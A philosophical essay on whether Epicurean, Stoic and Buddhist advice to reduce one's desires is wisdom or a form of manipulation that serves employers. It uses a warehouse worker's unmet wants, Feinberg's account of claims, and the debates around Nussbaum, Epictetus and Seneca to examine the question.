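# Whether teaching people to want less is wisdom or manipulation

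## The advice to want less and the suspicion it meets

A person who wants more than she has can try to get more or to change what she wants. Epicureans and Stoics in the Greek and Roman world, and Buddhists in India, recommended the second. They taught, in quite different ways, that someone who reduces or redirects her desires can be content in circumstances that make other people miserable. The advice still attracts followers. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle describes a run of recent bestsellers on Stoicism and an annual "Stoic Week" with 7,000 participants. But people have long suspected that a ruler, master or employer who praises contentment may only be trying to save money, because contented people cost less to keep. People now also take personal advice from AI systems, and the companies that build them have their own reasons to want contented users.

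A woman who works in a warehouse might want higher pay, a shorter commute and a promotion to shift lead, and get none of them in two years. When she complains, someone might tell her that her pay, her commute and her manager's decisions don't depend on her, but her effort and judgement do, so she should want only those and nobody will be able to disappoint her.

The advice to want less closely resembles the teaching of Epictetus, a Stoic of the first and second centuries CE. In *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus*, he says that opinion, desire and aversion are up to us, and that property, reputation and public office are not. He argues that whoever can give or withhold what a person wishes for is that person's master, so anyone who wants to be free should wish for nothing that depends on others.

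The same answer could come from an old friend, from a wellbeing app that the woman's employer pays for, or from an AI assistant whose developers score it on how content its users are. The friend gains almost nothing if she follows the advice. The employer may save the cost of a raise. The assistant's score goes up whether she gets the promotion or stops wanting it. An adviser's interest is whatever the adviser, or the people it works for, stands to gain when someone follows the advice. That interest differs in all three cases, even though the wording is the same.

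Epictetus said that a person's master is whoever has power over what that person wants or wants to avoid. A warehouse worker who no longer cares about promotion is freer in this sense, because her manager cannot use the prospect of one to get unpaid overtime from her. But her indifference can also benefit him, because she has stopped asking him for anything.

### The fraction of wants met

The three traditions share an idea that can be written as a fraction: the number of a person's wants that are met, divided by the total number she has. Suppose the worker has ten wants and six are met, including steady hours and colleagues she likes. She lacks the pay, commute and promotion she wants, and more than two days' notice of her shifts. Her fraction is 6/10, or 0.6. If she gets two of those four things, it rises to 8/10, or 0.8. If she instead stops wanting all four, it rises to 6/6, or 1.0, without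 any change in the warehouse.

It is worth setting the two methods side by side, because dropping wants looks more powerful in that example than it is.

| Unmet wants dealt with | Fraction if she gets them | Fraction if she drops them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 4 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

In general, if a person has *h* wants and *m* of them are met, meeting *k* more brings the fraction met to (*m* + *k*)/*h*, while dropping *k* unmet wants brings it to *m*/(*h* − *k*). The first fraction is larger as long as some wants remain unmet; when none do, both equal 1. Meeting a want therefore raises the fraction a little more than dropping one. Dropping a want is attractive because it seems to take only the person who has it, whereas a raise takes the employer's money and a shorter commute takes a new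 flat or a new bus route.

The idea is much older than the notation. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, quotes Epicurus, the founder of the Epicurean school, as advising that the way to make a man named Pythocles rich was not to give him more money but to "subtract from his desires." Seneca thought the advice applied equally well to honours, pleasures and length of life, and he called the saying public property. Epicurus was writing about Pythocles to Idomeneus, a powerful minister of state, and Seneca records no reply from Pythocles. This famous sentence is therefore advice to a powerful man about how to enrich someone else without giving him money.

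A related line from Seneca risks the same change of tone. In *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, he says that the poor man is the one who craves more, and asks what it matters how much a man has in his safe or his warehouse. The warehouse belongs to the rich man, and a person who loads trucks in one may hear the thought differently, particularly if the owner is the one saying it.

Thomas Carlyle, the nineteenth-century essayist, wrote the advice to want less as algebra. In *Sartor Resartus* he recommends raising the "Fraction of Life" by shrinking the denominator, and adds that one divided by zero gives infinity. Bacon (1993), in *Dividing By Zero*, reads the metaphor as both confirming and undercutting its own advice, since a person who practises self-denial is still trying to control her destiny. The fraction of wants met also breaks down when the denominator is zero, because someone who wants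 nothing has no wants to meet, and 0/0 is undefined.

The fraction is also crude. It counts every want equally, so wanting enough money to cover the rent counts the same as wanting better coffee. It also covers only a single moment. If her favourite colleague leaves next month, a want she had counted as met becomes unmet. Still, the fraction is good enough to show why the worker might take the advice and why her employer might like her to.

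### Who gave the advice, and what they promised

The Epicureans, followers of Epicurus (341–270 BCE), had an undeserved reputation for luxury. Epicurus taught in Athens on a property called the Garden. In *Letter to Menoeceus*, he defines pleasure as "the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul", and he expected bread and water to supply much of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005), he saw philosophy primarily as therapy and blamed extreme desires on anxiety, which he traced mainly to an unacknowledged fear of death and of punishment after it. He wanted his pupils to be "contented with little if we have not much", but he did not ask them to be poor, and they were free to enjoy a good dinner when one came along.

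The Stoics took their name from a painted porch in the Athenian marketplace, where Zeno of Citium and his pupils met from about 300 BCE. The school lasted into Roman imperial times, and its best-known later members are Seneca, Epictetus and the emperor Marcus Aurelius. They promised more than calm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* summarises them, virtue is sufficient for happiness, and the sage, a person of complete moral and intellectual perfection, is immune to misfortune. The sage is not numb, since joy and goodwill remain once fear and distress have gone. Nor must a Stoic be indifferent to money in the everyday sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives health, wealth and education as examples of what the school called preferred indifferents, things worth choosing on which happiness does not depend. A Stoic in the warehouse may apply for the promotion.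 (Marcus Aurelius, incidentally, gave much of his Stoic advice to himself, in a private notebook, so that adviser and advised were the same man.)

The Buddha taught in northern India in roughly the fifth century BCE. In his first discourse, the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta* (available in English on Access to Insight), he tells five monks that not getting what one desires is suffering, that suffering originates in craving (*taṇhā*), and that it ends when a person gives up craving completely. He warns them against both self-punishment and indulgence. He promises calm, insight, enlightenment and finally Nibbana (nirvana in Sanskrit), the end of craving and with it of rebirth. Some wanting remains along the way. Tricycle points out that the Buddha opposed craving but counted *chanda*, the aspiration to follow the path, as part of the path.

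The worker who gets from 0.6 to 1.0 by striking out every want she has failed to meet is taking a shortcut that none of these teachers would quite recognise. An Epicurean, a Stoic or a Buddhist would examine the whole list, including the six wants she has met, and ask what kind of want each one is. They would question her attachment to steady hours as well as her wish for a raise, because she could lose the steady hours too. In his discourse, the Buddha counts separation from what is pleasant as suffering, along with failing to get what one desires. The fraction shows the result all three schools wanted, an end to the frustration of unmet wants, but leaves out most of how they meant to reach it.

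### Wanting a raise and being owed one

Philosophers still disagree about what a desire is. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2023) report in *The Therapy of Desire in Times of Crisis* that even the prevailing view, which treats desire as a mental state that rests on needs and goes beyond them, is controversial. For the worker's case, it is enough to define desire more narrowly, as wanting something whose absence can frustrate the person who wants it. Epictetus also links desire to frustration in the second chapter of *The Handbook*, where he warns that whoever fails to get what he desires is disappointed.

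A preference can be much less intense. To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher and to choose it when given the chance. The worker can prefer a higher wage to a lower one and take it whenever somebody offers it, yet not be distressed at going without it.

A person's claim is different, because it concerns what other people owe her. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard account in *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970). He writes that to make claim to something is "to demand as due", and to have a claim is to have "a case meriting consideration". A highwayman demands his victim's purse but does not claim it, since he does not pretend that it is his by right. A person can also have a claim without pressing it or even knowing that she has it.

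On Feinberg's account, she has a stronger claim to some of the things she wants than to others. If the company has failed to pay her for hours she worked under her contract, she has a valid claim, which is what Feinberg means by a right. If she wants more than the contract says, she may have a claim in his weaker sense. Rising rents or what the warehouse across the road pays may entitle her to a fair hearing, though the company can still refuse. Her claim to the promotion depends on the company's rules. If it published conditions for the post and she has met them, she can demand the job as her due. If she has only done excellent work, Feinberg would say that she deserves a reward, meaning that it would be fitting for her employer to give her one but she cannot insist on it. She probably has no claim on anyone over her commute, unless the company moved the site after promising not to.

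A worker with unpaid wages is still owed them after she stops minding. In the same way, a creditor who has lost interest in a debt is owed the money until she acts to release the debtor, and no longer wishing to be paid doesn't release him. So the worker can stop needing the wages for her peace of mind and still claim them. An employer who treats her calm as settling the debt has confused no longer minding with giving up the claim.

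Feinberg's imagined country of Nowheresville gives a reason to care about the difference. Its people are kind and dutiful but have no notion of rights. Servants are grateful when a good master rewards them, and when he forgets, they do not complain or even feel aggrieved. Such people could easily have a fraction near 1.0. Feinberg still thinks they lack something of great moral importance, because claiming one's rights sustains self-respect and lets people look one another in the eye as equals. A Stoic could answer that self-respect should depend on one's own conduct, not on what others concede. The thought experiment does not refute this serious reply, but it does show that people can be contented and badly treated at the same time.

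The old texts do not fully separate desires from claims either. Epictetus says that a person making progress blames and accuses no one, and it is hard to see how anyone presses a claim for stolen wages without accusing somebody. Yet he also advises a reader whose duty takes him to a powerful man's house to expect a locked door, go anyway, and bear what happens. The worker could go to her manager's office in the same spirit. But if she no longer wants the raise, she has one less reason to go, and this is what makes the employer's app suspect.

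The suspicion is that the advice is manipulation, which in ordinary speech means influence that works by trickery, by pressure or by going around a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both force and honest argument, and finds no agreed definition. Everyday examples include making someone feel guilty about what she prefers, exaggerating the drawbacks of an option, and getting her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on yours. An app could do all of these to the worker with a daily message about how miserable shift leads are. The advice she actually received contains no threat and no obvious lie, and a Stoic would call it true. But a speaker can also manipulate with accurate information, by choosing what to present and what to leave out, so checking that each sentence is true would not rule out manipulation.

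The same worker could hear the same advice, word for word, from two different people. What could make one of them wise and the other manipulative?

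## How Epicurus sorted desires and trained his pupils

Epicurus would have asked about each want on the warehouse worker's list what would happen if she went without it. In the *Letter to Menoeceus*, he calls some desires natural and others groundless, or empty. He says some of the natural ones are also necessary for happiness, bodily comfort or survival.

He gives no examples there. The examples come from an ancient note of uncertain authorship, which Anderson (2004) prints alongside the forty short maxims in *The Principal Doctrines of Epicurus*. The last column of the table applies the same tests to the worker.

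| Kind of desire | Test | Ancient example | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and necessary | Getting the thing removes a pain | Drink, for someone thirsty | Money for rent and food |
| Natural but unnecessary | Getting it varies a pleasure and removes no pain | Expensive food | Better coffee |
| Empty | Getting it removes no natural pain, and the wish for it comes from a false belief | Kingship, or statues in one's honour | Being looked up to as shift lead |

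Epicurus was sorting desires rather than things, and people can want the same thing for different reasons. If the worker wants the promotion because her pay doesn't cover the rent, her desire is natural and necessary. If she wants it so that she can eat out more, her desire is natural but unnecessary. If she wants it because she believes that a person with nobody under her doesn't count for much, her desire is empty, and an Epicurean would try to correct the belief. Augustin (2011), in *Patient-Relativity and the Efficacy of Epicurean Therapy*, explains that the Epicureans thought false beliefs about what is good and bad produce empty desires, which make people ill in the soul.

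Empty desires have no limit because nothing fully satisfies them. Thirst is a pain that water ends. According to the third maxim, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius copies out in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), pleasure is greatest once all pain has gone, so drinking more water after that does not increase it. A man who wants a statue of himself had no such pain to begin with, so he cannot feel when he has had enough, and the city can always put up a bigger statue of somebody else. Seneca, in *On the Renown which my Writings will Bring you*, compares the belly to a creditor who can be sent away for little money if one pays only what one owes, not everything one can afford.

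Epicurus assured his pupils that whatever is natural is easy to get. In *Being Epicurean*, Long points out that this assumes people live where basic goods are available. If the worker's wages don't cover her rent, Epicurus's scheme counts her desire to cover it as necessary and gives her no reason to drop it, so an employer who quotes him to persuade her to want less has misread him.

### Why enough was supposed to be the most

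Epicurus thought that people feel a need for pleasure only when its absence pains them. Hunger makes bread delicious, and once the hunger has gone, bread has given as much pleasure as a banquet could. Diogenes Laertius reports that Epicurus accepted two sorts of pleasure. Joy and delight consist in motion, while peace of mind and freedom from pain are pleasures of rest. The Cyrenaics, a rival school that also made pleasure the goal, recognised only pleasures of motion. Epicurus ranked pleasures of rest highest and held that a person with no pain and no fear can vary her pleasure but can't increase it.

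This is hard to believe, because if two people are free of pain, the one eating a splendid dinner seems to be enjoying herself more than the one eating barley. Epicurus has to deny this, and if he is wrong, a pupil who loses her taste for splendid dinners has lost something.

Epicurus also argued from the fear of loss. He held that pains of the mind are worse than pains of the body, because the body suffers only in the present while the mind also suffers over the past and the future. A woman who can do without a splendid dinner eats it in peace, spared the worry she would have felt beforehand if she needed it. This is why he said that the people who enjoy luxury most are those who need it least. A reader can accept this argument and still reject the doctrine that pleasure has a ceiling.

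It also explains why Epicurus wanted his pupils to be able to live on little but didn't require them to do so. He recommended getting used to plain food because it is healthy, helps a person meet life's demands without hesitation, puts her in better condition for an occasional costly meal, and makes her unafraid of bad luck. None of these reasons rules out accepting the costly meal.

Epicurus set aside certain days to eat very little, according to Seneca's letter *On Festivals and Fasting*. He wanted to see whether he fell short of complete happiness, by how much, and whether the shortfall was worth a great effort to make up. He boasted of managing on less than a penny, while his friend Metrodorus, who had made less progress, needed a whole one. The fasting was a real test because he might have found that the shortfall mattered. Unlike a person on low pay, he could stop whenever he liked.

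The sorting also helps explain Epicurus's famous advice to Idomeneus to enrich young Pythocles by subtracting from his desires. He meant the desires that more money would increase but never satisfy, and can hardly have meant thirst. Seneca himself extended the advice to honours and long life. He is a well-read but uneven source. *Not as a Deserter But as a Spy* (2016) counts more than eighty references to Epicurus and his circle in Seneca's works, including over forty direct quotations, and finds him painstakingly accurate in some places and apparently wilfully misleading in others.

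### Argument, memory and frank criticism

Seneca preserves another line that Epicurus wrote to Idomeneus while trying to draw the minister away from a showy public life. Epicurus promised that his letters would make Idomeneus more famous than anything he now cherished would. Yet fame is much like statues, which are on the list of things not worth wanting, so Epicurus seems to have been willing to use an empty desire as bait. Seneca doesn't object to this, but observes that the promise came true and makes the same one to his own correspondent.

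Epicurus treated his pupils mainly with argument. His best-known argument is about death. Good and evil require awareness, he said, and death ends awareness, so death is neither good nor evil for the person who has died. Nobody has a sound reason to suffer in advance over something that won't hurt when it comes. He said that a pupil who accepts this loses the yearning for immortality, which is an unlimited desire.

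Many philosophers have not accepted it. Augustin cites Thomas Nagel among the doubters and gives the objection that death takes away the pleasures a person would otherwise have had, whether or not she is there to miss them. Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BCE, evidently saw that one argument would not calm everybody. In *On Death* he takes up ten reasons for fearing death, including dying young, dying childless, dying at sea and leaving one's enemies to prosper.

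Pupils also memorised Epicurus's teachings. He told Menoeceus to practise his precepts day and night, alone and with a like-minded friend. The 1925 editor of Diogenes Laertius notes that Epicurus set great store by memorised summaries, and compares the forty maxims to a catechism. Some two centuries after Epicurus, Cicero rhetorically asked an Epicurean which of his school had not learned them. A person who finds the argument about death convincing by day may still lie awake at night, when a sentence she knows by heart is more help than a proof she has to reconstruct.

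Part of the training was what Philodemus called frank criticism. His treatise on it, which Augustin describes as essentially notes from the lectures of the school's head, Zeno of Sidon, deals with pupils who hide their faults. Some were ashamed, while others thought themselves better people than the teacher or did not believe they had done anything wrong. So the school expected pupils to report one another. Philodemus insisted that an informer was acting as a friend, because he wanted the other person to improve, whereas a slanderer wanted praise for himself. This distinction depends entirely on the informer's motive, which the person he reports can't inspect.

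Teachers worked from such reports and from outward signs, and Philodemus admitted that even a perfectly wise teacher would sometimes misdiagnose a pupil. When a pupil did not see how bad his condition was, the teacher tried to frighten him with a vivid picture of it. Philodemus describes angry men blundering into walls and ditches, tearing out eyes, and ending in exile. A teacher might also liken the pupil to a vengeful Apollo or Dionysus. But according to the first of the maxims, a blessed and eternal being feels no anger, so the teacher was using a comparison he believed to be false.

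### Nussbaum's objection and the replies

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2009), in *The Therapy of Desire*, a book first published in 1994, takes seriously the ancient comparison between philosophers and doctors, and she thinks that the Epicureans practised a troubling kind of medicine. Banicki (2015), in *Therapeutic Arguments, Spiritual Exercises, or the Care of the Self*, sets out the list of features behind her judgement. Any therapeutic argument aims at the pupil's good, answers to her deep wishes or needs, and fits her particular case. Five further features are contested:

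- The therapy aims at the health of the individual and not of the community.
- Practical reason is valuable only as a means.
- Consistency, clear definitions and the other standard virtues of argument are valuable only as means.
- The teacher has authority over the pupil.
- The teacher discourages the pupil from looking into rival views.

On this account, the Epicureans have all five and the Stoics have none. Nussbaum sees the Epicurean pupil as passive, because she receives a cure without learning to examine it. This objection would hold even if the cure worked, since a pupil who has heard only one side cannot tell whether she agrees because the reasons are good or because she has met no others. And if her teacher values argument only for its effects, he has no principled reason to give her a sound one.

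Augustin defends the practice by extending the medical comparison. A doctor who treats a hairline fracture with a cast and a shattered leg with surgery isn't being inconsistent, and an Epicurean argument should likewise suit the person it is for. Nor is it a fallacy to bring up a pupil's character when the question is whether his character needs help. This is a good defence of frightening pictures that happen to be true, but a much weaker one of the angry gods. Augustin says that Epicureans typically used feeble arguments to get people into treatment, not to cure them once there. That limits the damage, but it puts the false premises at the start, when a newcomer knows least about the school and is least able to catch them.

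Bernard Williams, reviewing Nussbaum's book in the London Review of Books, makes a point about the ancient Sceptics that also applies here. The Sceptics claimed to give weak arguments to mild cases, as a doctor gives a mild drug. Williams replies that a sound argument is good medicine, without the dangerous side effects of a strong drug, and that bad arguments are the ones likely to make people ill.

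Another reply to Nussbaum is that the Epicureans did not value knowledge only as a remedy. Elena Nicoli of Radboud University titled her reassessment of Nussbaum *The Pleasure of Knowledge*, and Cassius (2018) recommended it to a forum of present-day Epicureans in *Responses to Nussbaum's Criticism That Epicureanism Is Not A Real Philosophy*. The title suggests an argument that Nussbaum's critics can use. If understanding something is itself a pleasure, an Epicurean has a reason to want it even when nothing ails him. Epicurus counted pleasures of the mind as real pleasures, but he also wrote to Pythocles that the study of the heavens is worth pursuing only as far as it brings pleasure and keeps off pain. These positions are consistent, but they give truth no value of its own, so an Epicurean would find it hard to object to a pleasant and calming mistake.

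Historians have also questioned whether Epicurean pupils were docile and isolated. *Constructing One Another* (2018) reads Philodemus as describing a therapy in which members of the community treat one another. *Epicurus and the Epicurean Tradition* argues that Epicurus, who admitted taking important ideas from his predecessors, was also more open to his contemporaries than people usually think, and that later Epicureans combined loyalty to him with ideas from outside. Both findings count against Nussbaum, though a school's leading writers could read their rivals while its beginners recited maxims.

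The satirist Lucian tells of Alexander, a fraudulent prophet who burned the *Principal Doctrines* in a marketplace because Epicureans kept exposing him. In the passage Anderson reproduces, Lucian praises the book for giving its readers independence of mind and protection against phantoms and marvels. This is some evidence that the book's readers were not passive in every respect, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed as quickly if Epicurus had misled them.

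Williams himself doubts more generally that philosophy, if that means rigorous argument, could cure the kind of misery that people take to priests and doctors, and he wonders how many people in antiquity really believed it could. He thinks the Epicureans had the best case among the ancient schools, because they blamed fear on particular false beliefs that an argument might refute. But he still finds them too rationalistic to take entirely seriously as therapists.

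This doubt makes Nussbaum's objection harder to answer. If arguments alone do not cure people, then any success the Garden had must have depended a good deal on repetition, friendship, fear of being reported and respect for the master. Philodemus partly concedes this when he has the teacher frighten pupils whom reasoning has failed to move. Such influences may be kind, as they often are among friends, but they could also make a person content with a doctrine that was false or that mainly suited the teacher.

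### What the Garden got in return

Epicurus gained loyal followers. Diogenes Laertius, who is not neutral and calls Epicurus's critics stark mad, says that Epicurus's friends outnumbered whole cities and that the "siren-charms of his doctrine" held them fast. Diogenes names one exception, Metrodorus of Stratonicea, who left for the rival philosopher Carneades, probably more than a century after Epicurus died. Williams is less enthusiastic and sees an exaggerated respect for the master in the Garden.

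The training would have encouraged people to stay. Pupils learned to need little from the wider world, but they practised with like-minded friends and relied on those friends to notice their faults. Anyone who left would have lost these friends as well as the lessons.

Epicurus also had something to gain from publicity. Hostile writers accused him of flattering Idomeneus and two others because they had published his private teachings. They also claimed that he wrote to Pythocles, the young man whose desires he wanted to reduce, that he would sit and await his "divine advent". Diogenes Laertius repeats these charges in order to reject them. If the letters are genuine, they may show only that Epicurus was affectionate and wrote effusively.

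Any financial gain to Epicurus is harder to trace. Seneca imagines the Garden's caretaker welcoming a visitor with barley-meal and water and describing a cure "that demands no fee". A host saves money when guests are content with barley, but Epicurus had much less to gain from their contentment than an employer has from his workers', and Seneca says he ate as cheaply as they did. The caretaker does not mention who paid for the food. Epicurus's native land also honoured him with bronze statues, which Diogenes cites as proof of his goodwill to all.

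## How Stoics stop depending on what others control

Epicurus would have accepted the warehouse worker's need for rent money. Epictetus would have pointed out that her landlord can raise the rent and her manager can cut her hours, so if her peace of mind depends on the money, it depends on both of them.

Epictetus begins with the division that opens *The Handbook*, between what is up to us and what is not. Something is up to us only if nobody and nothing else can prevent it. Health is not up to us, since a careful person can still fall ill. Walking is not up to us either, since somebody stronger can hold us back, but the decision to walk is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus* translates his word for this capacity to choose, *prohairesis*, as "volition", and explains that he took it to be a person's true self. On his view, a person's body, job and reputation are only facts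 about their situation.

The next step, in the second chapter, is to redirect desire and aversion. Epictetus says that desire carries a promise of getting what we want, and aversion a promise of escaping what we want to avoid. Anyone averse to illness, poverty or death will be unhappy, because no one escapes all three. He tells readers to direct their aversion at their own faults instead, such as lying or cowardice. He advises beginners to give up desire entirely for now, because the only things worth desiring are good states of character, which they don't have yet.

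The Greek terms for "desire" and "aversion" are narrower than the English ones, so this does not mean the worker must stop wanting a raise. The Dickinson College Commentaries, a series of annotated classical texts, explain that "desire" here aims at something a person takes to be good, and "aversion" avoids something she takes to be evil. *Reservation in Stoic Ethics* (Brennan, 2000) adds that the Stoics treated every motive as a belief about value. Two different beliefs could lead the worker to ask for a raise. If she thinks her life will be bad without it, she has an emotion, which for a Stoic is a false belief. If she thinks more pay is the sort of thing it makes sense to pursue, she has what the Stoics called a selection, and her belief is true.

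To the Stoics, a worker who asks for a raise should judge her success by how she acts. Epictetus gives the example of a trip to the public baths, where people splash, shove, insult and steal. He advises the bather to set out wanting both to wash and to keep his will in good order. If the crowd spoils his bath, he can still keep his will in order. The worker can likewise go in wanting a raise and wanting to be honest and composed, and her manager can refuse her only the raise.

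### Preferred things and the archer

Why should she bother to go if a raise won't make her happy? In Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 edition), the Roman senator Cato gives the Stoic answer. Aristo, a dissident Stoic, had held that everything except virtue and vice is completely indifferent. Cato objects that this would throw life into confusion and make wisdom useless, since there would be nothing to choose between. So the Stoics ranked the indifferent things. The preferred ones, including health, wealth, fame and sound senses, have enough value to give a person reason to choose them over their opposites.

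Zeno's word for the preferred things literally means "promoted". He took it from royal courts, where people speak of promoting ministers but never of promoting the king. Virtue is the king, and health and money hold high office under it. (The job of shift lead is therefore a promotion in both senses.)

Cato then compares living well to shooting at a target. An archer's final end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the target is something for him to choose but not to desire. If a gust of wind carries the arrow off after a perfect shot, he has still done what he set out to do. Cato also says wisdom is more like dancing than navigation, because a dancer succeeds in the dance itself, while a navigator has to reach port. Epictetus preferred the example of ball games, in which the players run hard for a ball that none of them thinks is worth anything.

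But an archer who didn't care where the arrow went would not aim very carefully. The worker has to try seriously for the raise, perhaps by finding out what other warehouses pay and choosing a good moment to ask. Klein explains in *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents* that the early Stoics considered it a failure of reason to neglect one's health and wealth in ordinary circumstances. In *The Works of Epictetus*, Epictetus says that he will never be Croesus, the proverbially rich king, yet does not neglect his property. He also thought it right to promote the interests of family and associates, so a Stoic could put the same effort into a colleague's raise.

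### "If nothing prevents it"

Stoics attached a condition, called a reservation, to their plans. Seneca's examples include "I shall sail, if nothing occurs" and "I shall be praetor, if nothing prevents". Several scholars, building on work by Brad Inwood, have taken the condition to be part of the wish itself. A worker would then wish to get the promotion unless something prevents it, so nothing could frustrate her wish.

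Brennan thinks that wishing for a promotion "unless something prevents it" is too empty to guide anybody. If "something prevents it" covers every way of failing, a woman with this wish is wishing either to get the promotion or not to get it, and that comes true even if she stays in bed. On his account, she simply wishes for the promotion and believes that she will get it unless something prevents it. The belief is just as empty, but that is no problem for a Stoic sage, who wants above all never to believe anything false. If she is turned down, her wish has still failed. Seneca admits this when he says that things do not all go as the sage desired, only as he thought they might.

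The reservation can spare her the pain of still wanting something after it has become impossible. Chrysippus, an early head of the school, said that he would pursue health as long as he didn't know the future. If he knew he was fated to be ill, he would want the illness, just as a foot with a mind of its own would want to get muddy when the whole person needed to cross the mud.

A manager would like workers to treat his decisions as fate. But when he refuses a worker's request, he settles only today's outcome. By Chrysippus's reasoning, she should keep trying for what she prefers while next month's outcome is still open. In a passage Brennan quotes, Marcus Aurelius tells himself to try persuading people first, and to act against their will when justice requires it. He should fall back on calm and use the obstacle to practise another virtue only if somebody stops him by force.

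Stoic theology makes resignation harder to avoid. The Stoics believed that a wise and benevolent god arranges everything, so on Brennan's account they had to regard "it would have been better if I had not fallen ill" as false. A Stoic worker can say that her manager acted badly, but she can't consistently add that things would have gone better if he had acted well.

Pupils prepared for losses by rehearsing them. Epictetus told them to practise from morning to evening, starting with a pot or a cup and moving on to a tunic, a dog, a horse and land, then to their own bodies, their children and their wives. He said a father kissing his child should remind himself that the child may die tomorrow. Many readers find this chilling, but Epictetus did not mean it to make the father care less. He also said that a parent who stays beside a desperately sick child behaves more naturally than one who runs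 away to weep.

### Why such a person is hard to threaten

Epictetus also had a political reason for the training. He says that people fear death, exile, prison and the loss of their property rather than Caesar himself, and that they love the money and offices Caesar gives out. So he calls whoever controls these things their master. He imagines a man who succeeds in becoming Caesar's friend, then sleeps badly and sits through dinner terrified of saying something foolish. Epictetus doesn't think comfort makes people any freer, and says that a tame lion is more of a slave the more easily it lives.

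Epictetus's model of a free man is Helvidius Priscus, a Roman senator. In his account, the emperor Vespasian told Helvidius to stay away from the Senate. Helvidius replied that the emperor could stop him being a senator, but that while he was one he had to go. Vespasian said he could attend if he kept quiet. Helvidius agreed, provided nobody asked for his opinion. Vespasian said he had to ask for it, and Helvidius said he would then have to give it honestly. When Vespasian threatened to kill him, Helvidius asked when he had ever claimed to be immortal.

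A threat works on someone who cares more about what he could lose than about what he plans to do. Helvidius wanted to act as a senator should more than he wanted to stay alive. Vespasian had him killed but couldn't make him agree. This freedom is real but very limited, and Isaiah Berlin, among others, later doubted that it should be called freedom.

Epictetus asks what good Helvidius did, as only one man. He answers that Helvidius did the good that a purple border does to a garment, since he was fine in himself and set an example to the rest. Epictetus doesn't say that anything in Rome changed. According to the biographer Suetonius, cited in a note to the 1890 translation, Helvidius treated Vespasian too haughtily, and the emperor tried to call off the execution when it was too late.

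Epictetus also observes that Vespasian would never have bothered to ban a more obliging senator, who would have sat like a statue or said whatever Caesar liked. An employer who hands out Stoic books hoping for quieter staff could end up with employees who, like Helvidius, refuse to be silenced. Or they might read only as far as the second chapter of *The Handbook* and stop asking for things.

### Why choose what is indifferent?

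Ancient critics thought that the Stoics could not explain their "preferred" things, such as health or a raise, which they called indifferent but still worth pursuing. Klein credits the objection to Carneades, a rival philosopher. If a raise contributes to a worker's happiness, it is a good, and the Stoics are wrong to call it indifferent. If it contributes nothing and she should pursue it anyway, then the Stoics are wrong that happiness is the only goal worth having. In the fourth book of *De Finibus*, Cicero complains to Cato that the Stoics say they "choose" health rather than "desire" it, yet value it no differently from people who call it a good.

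Klein's solution is to treat preferred things, such as health, as evidence of what is right. Because nature usually allots health to living creatures, the worker has a reason to believe that a healthy action is the right one. Health then isn't a second goal that could permanently conflict with virtue, and any conflict between pieces of evidence lasts only until she finds out the truth. Klein calls this a reconstruction and grants that the surviving texts do not fully spell it out. It also assumes that nature has a plan. A modern reader who doesn't believe in such a plan can still try to act well whatever the result, but she will need another explanation of why things like health are worth aiming at.

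The trouble shows up in an economist's version too. Ponthiere (2022), in *Epictetusian Rationality*, describes every outcome as a pair, made up of an act *a* that the person controls and circumstances *m* that she doesn't. On one reading of Epictetus, she is indifferent between any two outcomes that differ only in circumstances, so (*a*, *m*) ~ (*a*, *n*). Suppose that in circumstances *m* she ranks act *a* at least as high as act *b*. If her preferences are consistent, it follows that

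(*a*, *n*) ~ (*a*, *m*) ≽ (*b*, *m*) ~ (*b*, *n*)

and she must rank *a* at least as high as *b* in circumstances *n* as well. Ponthiere sees an advantage here. When he applies the same condition to desires instead of acts, it rules out desires that shift to fit whatever a person is able to get. But it also means that if the worker would rather apply than not when the post is open, she would rather apply when somebody else already has it. On his other reading, she is indifferent only between outcomes in which she has made the best reply to her circumstances. That reading lets her respond to events, but it doesn't rule out desires that adapt. The first reading is a fair picture of what the Stoics thought about happiness. As a guide to action it is closer to Aristo, whom they rejected.

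### Does the doctrine excuse injustice?

The philosopher Claudia Card asks why cruelty is wrong if, as the Stoics held, it does its victims no harm. Epictetus would say that it harms the cruel person. He says, for example, that a master who chains his slave is punished by the act itself, because human beings are gentle by nature. Card replies that cruelty harms the cruel person in this way only if it is already wrong.

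Seregin (2019), in *Stoicism and the Impossibility of Social Morality*, finds no Stoic answer that satisfies him. The Stoics argued that people steal and kill because they mistake money and pleasure for goods. That may explain why people do wrong, but it does not explain what makes their acts wrong. The Stoics could also say that a victim loses things she rightly prefers. Seregin thinks this brings back the earlier puzzle, because things that make no difference to anyone's happiness would then determine which acts are virtuous. He concedes that Card's objection also assumes, roughly, that right and wrong ultimately depend on the ordinary good and harm that people experience. He accepts this assumption but does not defend it in the paper.

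A Stoic who rejects the assumption can use Feinberg's idea of a claim. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking and returns it undamaged has wronged the neighbour without making him worse off. An employer who withholds the worker's wages wrongs her in the same way. This is a better answer than the ones Seregin considers, though a critic can still ask why anyone should owe her money that makes no difference to how well her life goes.

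A more popular criticism is that Stoicism makes people passive. In the philosophy magazine Epoché, Fleuss argues that Epictetus has little to offer people who want to change society. She was writing outside the British Parliament during the Extinction Rebellion climate protests. Epictetus teaches people not to be upset by a broken cup, but Fleuss objects that cups are replaceable, while most serious moral choices involve scarce goods and other people. She compares his advice to workplace mindfulness courses, which treat stress as the employee's personal problem and do nothing about its causes.

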